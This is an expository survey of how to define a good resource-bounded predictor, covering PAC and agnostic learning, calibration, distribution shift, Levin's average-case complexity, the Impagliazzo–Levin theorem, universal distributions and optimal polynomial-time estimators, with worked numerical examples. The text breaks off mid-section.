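# Defining a good bounded predictor across many input distributions

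## Predictors, input distributions and what "good" can mean

A bounded predictor is an algorithm that guesses the answer to a question about an input within a stated limit on time, memory, data or program length. Examples include a spam filter, a fast primality test that sometimes errs, and a program that estimates a patient's chance of readmission to hospital. In theoretical computer science, computational complexity theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer within its limits, and learning theory studies which answering rules an algorithm can find from examples. In both fields, a bounded predictor will usually be wrong on some inputs, and how much that matters depends on how often those inputs occur.

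### Inputs, answers and losses

Defining a good predictor requires a set of possible inputs, such as all strings of n bits, and an input distribution D, which gives the probability D(x) of each input x. In the simplest case, each input has one correct answer f(x), which is 0 or 1. In other cases, the same input can have different answers, and only the probability of each answer is fixed. For example, two patients with identical records may fare differently. The predictor h is an algorithm that outputs a label or a probability for each x. Its resource bound is usually polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Algorithms that meet this bound are called efficient.

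A loss function assigns a penalty to each guess. The 0-1 error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The squared error is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y the outcome. The expected loss of a predictor is its average penalty over inputs from the distribution. For the 0-1 error, this is the probability of a mistake.

The choice of loss affects which predictor is best. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) shows that when outcomes are partly random, 0-1 error favours the more likely label, while squared error favours the function closest to the true probabilities. The best label is "no relapse" both for a patient with a 30 percent chance of relapse and for one with a 1 percent chance, so only squared error rewards a predictor for telling the two patients apart.

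As an example, a classifier's inputs might fall into four groups, A, B, C and D, such as four hospitals or four languages. Labels are a fixed function of the input. The groups' shares of the inputs differ between training and testing, and the classifier has a different error rate in each group.

| Group | Training share | Test share | Error rate within group | Part of training error | Part of test error |
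|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 2% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| C | 15% | 20% | 4% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| D | 5% | 40% | 30% | 1.5 points | 12.0 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 3.2% | 13.4% |

"Training error" here means the error rate under the training distribution, which can be higher than the rate on the examples used to fit the classifier. Both columns use the same classifier, but its error rises from 3.2 to 13.4 percent because group D, where it performs poorly, grows from 5 to 40 percent of the inputs.

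### Learning from random examples

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). A learner knows a concept class, which is a set of candidate labelling functions, and one function f in the class produces the labels. In the usual modern form, the learner receives random inputs from a distribution D with their labels, and outputs a predictor. The class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner meets the following condition for every f in the class, every distribution D and all tolerances ε and δ between 0 and 1: given enough examples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a predictor whose error under D is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of unrepresentative examples, and the ε allows for rare inputs that even a typical sample will miss.

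In Valiant's original version, the random examples were all positive (inputs with label 1), the learner could also ask an oracle about inputs it chose, and the final program could never output 1 wrongly. The learner also had to run in polynomial time. The requirement that has lasted is that the learner succeed whatever the distribution.

A small example shows how one algorithm can work for every distribution. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, represent the concept of a man of "medium build" as a rectangle in the plane of height and weight, between 5'4" and 6'0" and between 150 and 185 pounds. The learner does not know this rectangle, so it outputs the smallest one that contains all the positive examples. That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the only errors are in the margin between the two. To bound the error,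 we can mark off a strip with probability ε/4 along each side of the true rectangle. If every strip contains at least one example, the margin has probability at most ε. The probability that a given strip contains none of m independent examples is at most (1 − ε/4)^m. Since there are four strips, (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, that is 351 examples. This bound holds however heights and weights are distributed, provided the predictor is later used on the same distribution that supplied the examples.

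Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable under all distributions if and only if its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Upright rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4.

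For one direction of the proof, suppose the class shatters 2m points, all equally likely, and the learner has m examples. At least half of the points are then unseen, and every labelling of them is consistent with some function in the class. The learner can only guess their labels, so if the labels come from coin flips, its average error is at least a quarter. In the other direction, any rule that picks a function from the class consistent with the data works if the sample is large enough. The general bound on sample size can be loose. For the rectangles and tolerances above, it is about 5,100 examples, while the direct argument needs 351.

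### What computation adds

The VC dimension counts examples and ignores running time. To see how far the two can come apart, one needs two ideas from cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a vanishing probability of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

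A pseudorandom function family is a set of efficiently computable functions, one for each secret key, such that no efficient algorithm that can query a function's values can distinguish a random member of the family from a function whose values are all set by coin flips. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom function families.

A family of pseudorandom functions with n-bit keys has at most 2^n members. Since shattering d points takes 2^d functions, its VC dimension is at most n. A modest number of examples therefore determines the function well enough, and a learner with unlimited time could try every key. But an efficient learner could be used to break the pseudorandomness. One could train it on values of an unknown function and test it on new inputs. Accuracy well above one half would reveal that the function came from the family, because a truly random function's values on new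 inputs can't be predicted. Valiant used an argument of this kind to conclude that, if good cryptography exists, some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn efficiently. A definition that omits the resource bound can therefore count a class as learnable even when no practical algorithm can learn it.

Another weakness of PAC learning is its assumption that some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Kearns and colleagues dropped this assumption and called the result agnostic learning, because the designer of the learner no longer claims to know what kind of function produced the labels. The labels might then be noise, so the definition can't require low error. Instead, for every joint distribution of inputs and labels, the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the best function in a reference class, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the best function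 errs on 20 percent of inputs and ε is 1 percent, an error of 21 percent is a success.

This weaker assumption makes learning harder. *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* (Kanade, 2026) gives the example of linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum of d features. Their VC dimension is only d + 1, so learning them takes relatively little data. Yet agnostic learning is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient algorithm) if the learner must itself output a linear classifier. The proof doesn't cover learners that may output any kind of predictor, but researchers conjecture that their task is hard as well.

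### Calibration

Predictors that output probabilities can be judged by a different standard, calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives probability p, a fraction p have the outcome. Kanade measures departures from this by the expected calibration error, which is the gap between each value the predictor outputs and the actual frequency of the outcome among inputs given that value, averaged over the distribution.

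Calibration, like error, depends on both the predictor and the input distribution. In the four-group example, suppose a second program predicts the chance that the classifier is wrong. If it outputs 3.2 percent for every input, it is perfectly calibrated in training, although it does not separate safe inputs from risky ones. Under the test shares, the classifier is wrong 13.4 percent of the time, so the program's calibration error is 10.2 percentage points. A program that outputs 1, 2, 4 or 30 percent according to the group is calibrated under both sets of shares, as long as nothing changes within the groups.

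Calibration is also related to squared error. Kanade shows that replacing each output with the actual frequency lowers the squared error by at least the square of the calibration error. For the constant program under test shares, moving the output from 3.2 to 13.4 percent lowers the squared error by exactly 0.102², or about 0.0104. The program that uses the groups has an even lower squared error, 0.098 compared with 0.116 for the corrected constant. Both programs are now perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't distinguish them.

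### Three choices in every definition

These definitions differ in the benchmark, in the distributions they cover, and in the order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every". Kearns and colleagues had already separated the benchmark from the distributions. Their framework has a "touchstone class" of functions against which the learner's loss is measured, and an "assumption class" of distributions that may generate the data.

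The benchmark in PAC learning is zero error, and in agnostic learning it is the error of the best member of a fixed class. A third option is to compare a predictor with the best efficient algorithm of any kind, which makes sense for questions that nobody can answer perfectly in the time allowed. A predictor with 13.4 percent error might be excellent by this third standard even though it fails badly by the PAC standard.

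*On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) distinguishes learning under every distribution, under one fixed distribution, and under a given class of distributions. If every distribution in the class is confined to the same 1,000 inputs, any concept class is learnable, even one of infinite VC dimension, because the learner can memorise labels. A lemma that Valiant illustrates with marbles in an urn shows that about 201,000 random draws are enough to have seen, with 99 percent confidence, all but 1 percent of the inputs by probability, whatever their frequencies. Requiring a predictor to learn under every distribution may be more than anyone needs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, object that this requirement includes distributions from which no efficient algorithm could draw even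 one example.

The order of the quantifiers is easier to overlook. Compare two requirements:

- There is a predictor h such that, for every distribution D in the set, h has error at most ε under D.
- There is a learner such that, for every distribution D in the set, the predictor it outputs after seeing examples from D has (with high probability) error at most ε under D.

If the set contains every distribution, h must be correct on every input to meet the first requirement. If h is wrong on even one input x, its error is 100 percent under the distribution that always produces x. Averaging over inputs therefore doesn't relax the requirement. The second requirement can still be met under that distribution, because the learner sees x with its label and can copy the label.

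The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the four groups. If the set contains all mixtures of the groups, and the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same, the fixed classifier's worst error is 30 percent, which occurs when every input comes from group D. A learner given examples from that mixture could fit a new classifier to group D and might do much better.

In practice, many predictors fall between the two requirements. People train them on examples from one distribution, freeze them, and then use them on inputs from another.

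### When the test distribution differs

Write P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the literature using one name for several things and several names for one thing, and proposed common definitions. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the probability of each answer, given the input, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers. In card-fraud detection, a new mix of customers would be covariate shift, and a new rule about which transactions count as fraud would be concept shift. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems where the input determines the answer causally, as they take it to do in fraud. In medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, they speak instead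 of a shift in how common each disease is.)

Covariate shift changes the weight on each mistake but not the best answer to each input. For a bounded predictor, this can change which compromise is best. In the four-group example, which is a pure covariate shift, a rule that gives up accuracy on group D to do well on group A is sensible in training but poor in the test.

How much can the error grow? Define the density ratio of an input as Q(x)/P(x), its probability in the test divided by its probability in training. Suppose that the ratio never exceeds some number B (which has nothing to do with group B), and let e(x) be 1 where the predictor is wrong and 0 elsewhere. Then

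error under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x) e(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) e(x) = B · (error under P).

In the example, the ratios are 0.4 for group A, 0.67 for group B, 1.33 for group C and 8 for group D, assuming that inputs within each group keep their relative frequencies. The largest ratio is 8, so B = 8 and the bound on the test error is 8 × 3.2 = 25.6 percent. The actual test error is 13.4 percent, because only 1.5 of the 3.2 points of training error come from group D and are multiplied by 8. But someone who knew only the total training error could not improve on the bound, because a classifier that made all its mistakes in group D, erring on 64 percent of it, would also have a training error of 3.2 percent, and its test error would be exactly 25.6 percent.

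The bound implies that a single predictor with error at most ε/B under P has error at most ε under every Q whose ratio stays below B, with no new examples. Reaching the lower error under P requires a larger sample. For the rectangles above, 5 percent error under every Q with ratio at most 8 takes about 2,800 examples from P instead of 351.

The derivation uses the same e(x) on both sides, so it requires the correct answers to stay fixed. It therefore fails under concept shift. If every label flips while the inputs keep their frequencies, B is 1, but the error rises from 3.2 to 96.8 percent.

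Even under pure covariate shift, the bound is useful only when B is fairly small. Error cannot exceed 100 percent, so with a training error of 3.2 percent the bound carries no information once B passes 31.25. If a fifth group, E, makes up one in 10,000 training inputs and one in ten test inputs, the ratio is 1,000 and the bound is 3,200 percent. If E never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and the training error gives no evidence about E, so the classifier could be wrong on every input in E and still have a training error of 3.2 percent.

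Splitting the test distribution preserves part of the guarantee. Inputs whose ratio is at most B contribute at most B times the training error, and the rest contribute at most their total probability. Suppose 90 percent of the test distribution is the old test mixture and 10 percent is group E, which is absent from training. The largest ratio among the old groups is now 7.2, so the error is at most 7.2 × 3.2 + 10, or about 33 percent. The true error is between 12.1 and 22.1 percent, depending on how the classifier does on group E. The added 10 comes from assuming that the classifier gets every unfamiliar input wrong, and this term dominates the bound as such inputs become common.

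Finding the right B is a separate problem, because B must bound the ratio for individual inputs, and group shares can hide large changes within a group. If the test shares stay at 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent, but all the test inputs from group D come from the 30 percent of that group on which the classifier fails, the test error becomes 41.4 percent. This is well above the 25.6 percent that the group shares seemed to guarantee. The ratio for those inputs is about 27, while a table of group shares would still show 8. Researchers are still studying how to estimate ratios that have no upper bound, as in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Better estimates help to reweight the existing training data, but they don't provide labels for inputs that almost never appeared in training.

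## Algorithms that succeed on average

The density-ratio bound extends a guarantee from a training distribution P to any test distribution Q that P covers well. Ideally, P would cover every Q a predictor is likely to encounter. Average-case complexity theory, which studies how algorithms perform on random inputs, shows when such a P exists and what it requires. Both depend on how much computation it takes to produce the inputs.

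In this field, the question is precisely defined, there are no examples to learn from, and the difficulty is computing the answer quickly enough. Most results concern NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, "Can this map be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match?" is in NP because a proposed colouring is easy to check. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time on every input. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, then every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs to the hardest NP problems, but those inputs may be rare.

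A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is the question and D gives a probability distribution over inputs for each size n.

### Why mean running time misleads

The obvious definition of success on average would require the mean running time to be polynomial in n. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, show what goes wrong. Suppose all n-bit inputs are equally likely, and an algorithm takes n² steps on every input except one, which takes 2^n steps. The slow input has probability 2^(−n), so it adds only 1 to the mean. Now run the algorithm on a machine that needs t² steps to do what the first machine did in t. Ordinary inputs take n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial, but the slow input takes 2^(2n) steps and adds 2^n to the mean. For n = 100, the figures are:

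| Machine | Steps on ordinary inputs | Steps on the slow input | Mean steps | Mean of steps^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10,001 | 10 |
| Slower | 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 |

Whether an algorithm counts as efficient should not depend on the machine it runs on, and changing the machine does not make the slow input any more common. The median running time avoids this problem, but an algorithm could take exponential time on a third of its inputs and still count as efficient by that measure. Any other percentile would be just as arbitrary.

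*Average Case Complete Problems* (Levin, 1986) gives a definition that such changes do not affect. In an equivalent form, a running time t(x) is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the mean of t(x)^ε is at most a constant times n. If a slower machine squares every running time, halving ε gives the same mean. The last column of the table uses ε = 1/4, and the running times on both machines satisfy the definition.

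The definition is also equivalent to a trade-off between time and rarity. For some ε > 0, some polynomial p and every T,

Pr[t(x) ≥ T] ≤ p(n) / T^ε.

With n = 100, p(n) = n² and ε = 1/2, at most 1 percent of inputs take 10^12 steps or more, and at most 0.01 percent take 10^16 or more. Impagliazzo interprets this as a contest between a problem poser and a solver in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). A poser who draws inputs at random needs at least about T^ε/p(n) draws to find one that takes the solver T steps, so the poser's advantage is at most polynomial.

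*Average Case Completeness* (1991) points out that an algorithm can run in polynomial time on almost all inputs and still be slow in Levin's sense. Suppose it takes 2^n steps on a fraction n^(−log₂ n) of inputs. At n = 100 that is about one input in 20 trillion, and the fraction shrinks faster than 1/n^c for any constant c. The algorithm still fails Levin's definition, which requires inputs that take 2^n steps to become exponentially rare.

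### "Don't know" and wrong answers

An algorithm can stop a slow run and output "don't know". Bogdanov and Trevisan show that this leads to another equivalent of Levin's definition. An errorless heuristic scheme takes an input and a tolerance δ, and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. It outputs either the right answer or "don't know", and the probability of "don't know" is at most δ. Stopping an algorithm that is polynomial on average after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps gives such a scheme, because by the trade-off above, at most a fraction δ of inputs take that long. Conversely, running a scheme with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer yields an algorithm that is polynomial on average. AvgP is the class of distributional problems that have an errorless heuristic scheme.

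A heuristic scheme has the same time limit, but it may give wrong answers, without warning, on a fraction δ of inputs. HeurP is the class of problems that have such a scheme. Here δ is the 0-1 error of a bounded predictor, but the scheme must also be able to reach any lower error rate when given more time. Every problem in AvgP is also in HeurP, because a guess can replace each "don't know". When Impagliazzo wrote in 1995, it was not known whether "all of NP is easy on average" means the same thing under both definitions.

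An algorithm that succeeds on average over one distribution can fail on another. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator stretches 50 bits to 100, and a program must decide whether a given 100-bit string is one of the generator's outputs. At most 2^50 of the 2^100 strings are outputs, so a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one in 10^15 uniformly random strings, but it is wrong on every string the generator produces.

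An errorless algorithm for the uniform distribution cannot fail in this way. It is never wrong on a 100-bit string, so it must answer "yes" or "don't know" on the generator's outputs. It still makes no errors under any other distribution on the same inputs, although it may answer "don't know" much more often. Such an algorithm would also break the generator by making its outputs easy to tell apart from random strings. With δ = 1/4, it answers "no" on almost three quarters of random strings and on none of the generator's outputs.

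### Inputs that an efficient process can produce

Levin's theory covered polynomial-time computable distributions, for which an efficient algorithm can compute the total probability of all strings up to x in alphabetical order. The uniform distribution is one example. In *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1992) proposed a wider class, the polynomial-time samplable distributions, for which an efficient algorithm that flips coins outputs each x with exactly the right probability. Every polynomial-time computable distribution is samplable, because an algorithm can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string at which the running total of probability passes it.

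The converse fails if one-way functions exist. In the simplest case, f is a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output. An algorithm can quickly choose x at random and output f(x) together with the first k bits of x, where k is also random. But anyone who could efficiently compute the probabilities of these outputs could invert f. Given y = f(x), they would compare the probabilities of (y, 0) and (y, 1). Only the pair containing the true first bit of x has positive probability. Repeating this for each later bit would recover all of x.

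The argument for samplability is that something has to produce the inputs. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, describe samplable distributions as those that realistic algorithms can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan add that whoever generates the inputs will in practice have about the same computing resources as the solver, so polynomial time should count as feasible for both. They note that one can argue the same for any distribution that occurs in nature, although this is an assumption, not a theorem.

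Samplable distributions also allow for an opponent who generates an input and knows something about it that the solver can't recover. This can't happen if the distribution is computable, because anyone can then work back from an input to coin flips that would have produced it. A hard input is therefore as hard for the opponent as for everyone else.

Impagliazzo illustrates what is at stake with five possible worlds, in which a Professor Grouse tries to set problems that the young Gauss cannot solve:

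- **Algorithmica:** P equals NP, or nearly so, and Gauss can solve anything whose answer Grouse could check.
- **Heuristica:** hard inputs exist, but every NP problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day.
- **Pessiland:** Grouse can easily generate hard problems, but he can't solve them either, because there are no one-way functions.
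- **Minicrypt:** one-way functions exist, so Grouse can generate hard problems together with their answers.
- **Cryptomania:** public-key cryptography is possible, and Grouse can agree on a problem and its answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens.

Nobody has proved which world is ours. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania the closest, since the RSA cryptosystem appeared to be secure.

Impagliazzo gives reasons to doubt that Heuristica is as good as Algorithmica for practical purposes. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose that solving takes twice as long as posing, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time T to pose, the second appears after 3T, the third after 9T, and the eleventh after about 59,000T. Inputs produced by long computations can therefore fall outside the guarantee. In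 his other example, chip design, an algorithm that can check most circuits may fail on the smallest circuit for a given task, which is the one the designer wants. Finding such circuits may take exponential time, so a guarantee for samplable distributions need not cover them.

### Domination and the hardest random problems

A distribution D′ dominates D if D(x) ≤ p(n) · D′(x) for some polynomial p and every x. This is the density-ratio bound with B = p(n), so an error of at most δ/p(n) under D′ guarantees an error of at most δ under D. A heuristic scheme can achieve an error of at most δ/p(n) in polynomial time because its running time is polynomial in the inverse of the allowed error.

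Levin used domination to compare problems. A reduction efficiently translates each input of one problem into an input of another that has the same answer. In an average-case reduction, the second problem's distribution must also dominate the distribution of the translated inputs. Otherwise the translation could send common inputs to rare ones on which the second problem's algorithm fails.

Levin proved that every NP problem with a computable distribution reduces to a single tiling problem, so if the tiling problem is easy on average, all the others are too. The input to the tiling problem is a set of square tiles with letters at the corners and a random string of matching tiles, and the task is to extend the string to a full square.

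The main step uses compression to make an arbitrary computable distribution look nearly uniform. Bogdanov and Trevisan's version of the proof gives each input x a code of at most 1 + log₂(1/D(x)) bits. An input with probability 1/1,000 gets at most 10 bits, and coin flips produce any particular 10-bit string with probability 1/1,024. The uniform distribution over codes therefore dominates the distribution of codes for inputs drawn from D.

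An algorithm must compute running totals of probability to find the code, and it can't do this for some samplable distributions. The outputs of the pseudorandom generator contain only 50 bits of information, but no efficient algorithm can compress them to close to that length. Researchers therefore suspected that samplable distributions might be much harder than computable ones.

### The Impagliazzo–Levin theorem

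Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if every NP problem has an efficient randomised heuristic scheme under the uniform distribution, then every NP problem has one under every samplable distribution.

Bogdanov and Trevisan present a later proof, which Impagliazzo and Levin did not publish, that works by running the sampler backwards. The sampler S turns a string r of coin flips into an input x = S(r).

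1. "Is the answer to L on input S(r) yes?" is an NP question about r, and r is uniform. By assumption, some efficient algorithm A answers it correctly for most r.
2. The solver sees only x. Recovering a suitable r looks hopeless if S is a one-way function. But if NP is easy on uniform inputs, one-way functions don't exist.
3. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can take most inputs x and pick an almost uniform choice from the strings r that produce x. This is an earlier result of Impagliazzo and Luby. The choice must be almost uniform because A fails on a few strings, and a biased choice might favour them.
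4. The solver gives this r to A and outputs A's answer. A's own errors and two inaccuracies in the inversion each contribute at most δ/3, so the total error is at most δ.

The 1990 paper uses a more direct reduction. It hashes x, scrambling it into a shorter string of about log₂(1/D(x)) bits, the length an ideal code would have. Since D(x) may be infeasible to compute, the reduction guesses the length. About one guess in n is right, so enough repetitions make a correct guess almost certain. The reduction can detect success because it requires a checkable proof of "yes" instead of a bare answer.

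*Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case* explains that a problem with an arbitrary samplable distribution may look contrived. The theorem addresses this concern by letting researchers look for hard problems among the simple computable distributions and still draw conclusions about all samplable ones. Accordingly, recent work such as *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) requires the distributions in DistNP, its average-case counterpart of NP, to be samplable.

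The theorem implies much less about individual problems. Its proof solves each NP problem by way of a different one, so a particular problem can be easy on uniform inputs and hard under some other samplable distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan also stress that the theory has not explained why natural problems are hard under natural distributions, such as randomly generated logic formulas.

### One distribution that covers all others

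The theorem allows a different algorithm for each samplable distribution, but a single distribution that dominated all of them would allow one algorithm for all. Ben-David and colleagues construct such a distribution for samplers with a fixed time limit. They list all programs, cut each off after a time quadratic in the length of its output, and mix their outputs, giving program number i a weight proportional to 1/i². The mixture is samplable, and it dominates the i-th sampler with a factor of about 1.64 i². Padding the inputs extends the construction to problems whose samplers have other polynomial time limits.

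This factor doesn't grow with n, but it can be very large. A sampler with a 100-bit program may have a number near 2^100. Guaranteeing even 50 percent accuracy under that sampler would require an error below about 2^(−200) under the mixture.

Removing the time limit gives the universal distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x the probability m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), and these probabilities sum to at most 1 because of the condition on the language. A string of a million zeros has a short program, so its probability is fairly high. Most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves, so their probabilities are extremely low.

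According to a theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the universal distribution m dominates every distribution D that a program can compute or approximate from below, with a constant factor of about 2 to the power of the length of D's shortest program. m therefore looks like an ideal substitute for an unknown distribution. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that, in Bayesian prediction, using m is provably as good as using the true prior whenever that prior is computable.

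Li and Vitányi showed in 1992 that, because of this coverage, the mean running time under m of any algorithm A that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

1. Let T(n) be A's longest running time on n-bit inputs, and let w be the first n-bit input, in alphabetical order, that takes this long.
2. Given n, a short program can find w by running A on all 2^n inputs and keeping the slowest. So K(w) ≤ K(n) + c, where c depends on A but not on n. Hence m(w) ≥ 2^(−c) · m(n).
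3. The total probability that m gives to all n-bit strings is at most a constant C times m(n), because m dominates the distribution of lengths that m itself produces.
4. Among n-bit strings, w therefore has probability at least 2^(−c)/C. The mean running time is at least this constant times T(n), and it cannot exceed T(n).

The same idea applies to errors. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that if an efficient algorithm for a decidable question errs with probability at most 1/n³ under m restricted to n-bit inputs, then it errs on only finitely many inputs. If it errs on some n-bit input, a program containing n can find the first such input, so that input has a description of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. Its probability is therefore at least about 1/(n (log₂ n)²), which is greater than 1/n³ for large n. So the algorithm makes no errors beyond some input length, and a finite table can correct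 its errors on shorter inputs.

The universal distribution m covers all the others by giving weight to every input with a short description. "The n-bit input on which A does worst" is a short description, so A can succeed on average under m only if it also does well on its worst input. The single distribution m therefore has nearly the same effect as the earlier set of distributions, which required a fixed predictor to be right on every input because it contained every point mass.

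### What remains under a time limit

No algorithm can sample from m or compute it exactly, so no efficient process produces outputs distributed according to m. The search for w also takes at least 2^n runs of A, far more than a polynomial-time sampler can perform. The time-limited mixture can therefore dominate its samplers while giving w almost no weight.

This leaves room for Heuristica, a world where NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. Researchers have been unable to rule it out. One standard method would be a reduction that solves one of the hardest NP problems on every input by giving an average-case algorithm a set of queries fixed in advance. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that such a reduction exists only if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, so this method will probably fail.

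Average-case success still implies something about individual inputs. Let K^poly(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x in polynomial time. The difference K^poly(x) − K(x) is the computational depth of x, and it is large for strings that have a short description but take a long time to produce from it. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a result of Antunes and Fortnow. Under a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, a question is easy on average under all samplable distributions if and only if some algorithm answers it on every input x in time

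2^O(K^poly(x) − K(x) + log |x|),

where |x| is the length of x. For a typical random string, both complexities are close to |x|, so the bound is polynomial. It is also polynomial for a string of zeros, where both are small. A 1,000-bit string with K = 100 and K^poly = 900 has depth 800, and the bound allows time exponential in 800. A version of the theorem that uses randomised programs needs no unproven assumption.

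Impagliazzo and Levin asked whether a resource-limited universal distribution could also be used for prediction. If the limit is on memory, the probabilities are computable, but computing them may take exponential time. If the limit is on time, one-way functions, which cryptography depends on, would prevent efficient prediction, as they would efficient learning. Without them, an efficient algorithm could almost always estimate the probability of the next value in an unknown sequence, given only a polynomial limit on the time taken to generate the sequence.

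## Predictors that no efficient rival can beat

A heuristic scheme must be able to reach any error rate, however low, given enough time. If one-way functions exist, some questions have no such scheme, but some guesses about their answers are still better than others. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's optimal polynomial-time estimators make this precise by comparing a predictor with every other efficient algorithm.

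Suppose someone sees the licence plate 7614829 and has a few seconds to estimate the chance that the number is prime. Roughly 6 percent of numbers of this size are prime. The last digit rules out the factors 2 and 5, and the digit sum of 37 rules out 3. Together these facts multiply the chance by 2 × 5/4 × 3/2 = 3.75, so a sensible answer is about 22 percent. Someone with enough time to find that 7614829 = 271 × 28099 should answer 0. The theory explains in what sense 22 percent was a good answer in those few seconds and 90 percent would have been a bad one.

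### The definition

Suppose a predictor has enough time but lacks information. It must estimate f(x) for an input x drawn from a distribution D, but it sees only part of x, such as the last digit. Among all functions of the last digit, the conditional expectation has the lowest mean squared error. For each digit, it gives the average of f(x) over the inputs that end in that digit. We can get a computational version by replacing "functions of the last digit" with "functions that an efficient algorithm can compute".

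Let D_k be an input distribution for each size k, and let f(x) be the answer, which is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no question. An efficient predictor P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient rival Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the mean over inputs from D_k and any coin flips the algorithms make, and ε(k) vanishes as k grows. The term ε may depend on Q. Without it, a rival could win at a few small sizes just by storing the answers. How fast ε must vanish is a choice, and much of the theory's practical meaning depends on it.

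Some versions also give the algorithms advice, a string that depends on k but not on the particular input. One can think of the advice as the result of a long computation done beforehand, although for some problems no algorithm could compute it.

A heuristic algorithm's error must vanish. Every heuristic algorithm is also an optimal estimator, and if a problem has a heuristic algorithm, all its optimal estimators have vanishing error too. If it has none, an optimal estimator can have a large error as long as no efficient algorithm does noticeably better. Moving from heuristic algorithms to optimal estimators is like moving from PAC to agnostic learning, with all efficient algorithms as the reference class.

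The licence-plate example is only informal, because polynomial-time algorithms can test primality. An optimal estimator for primality would have to be almost always right. An estimate of 22 percent could be optimal only against a more restricted class of rivals, such as very fast parallel algorithms.

### A question whose best answer is one half

An example from cryptography does fit the definition. Let g be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output, and let x and y be random k-bit strings. The predictor sees g(x) and y and must say whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. The input determines the answer, because only one x produces g(x). The answer is easy to compute from x and y, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from g(x) and y noticeably better than a coin flip, which makes it a hard-core predicate.

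The predictor that always outputs 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4. Suppose some efficient Q had an error of at most 1/4 − c. We could turn Q into a guesser that answers "yes" with probability Q(x). The guesser's probability of being wrong on an input is the distance between Q's output and the true answer, so the mean square of this probability is at most 1/4 − c. A mean is never more than the square root of the mean square, so the guesser is wrong at most √(1/4 − c) of the time, which is at most 1/2 − c. For example, a predictor with an error of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51 percent of the time. No efficient guesser can sustain a noticeable advantage over chance, so the constant 1/2 is optimal, and ε shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c.

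This proof relies on the unproven assumption that g is one-way. An unconditional proof that 1/2 is optimal here would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could recover x from g(x) and answer exactly.

### Optimality and orthogonality

The point on a plane closest to a given point is the one where the line connecting them is perpendicular to the plane. Optimal estimators have a similar property, with the error P − f corresponding to the connecting line.

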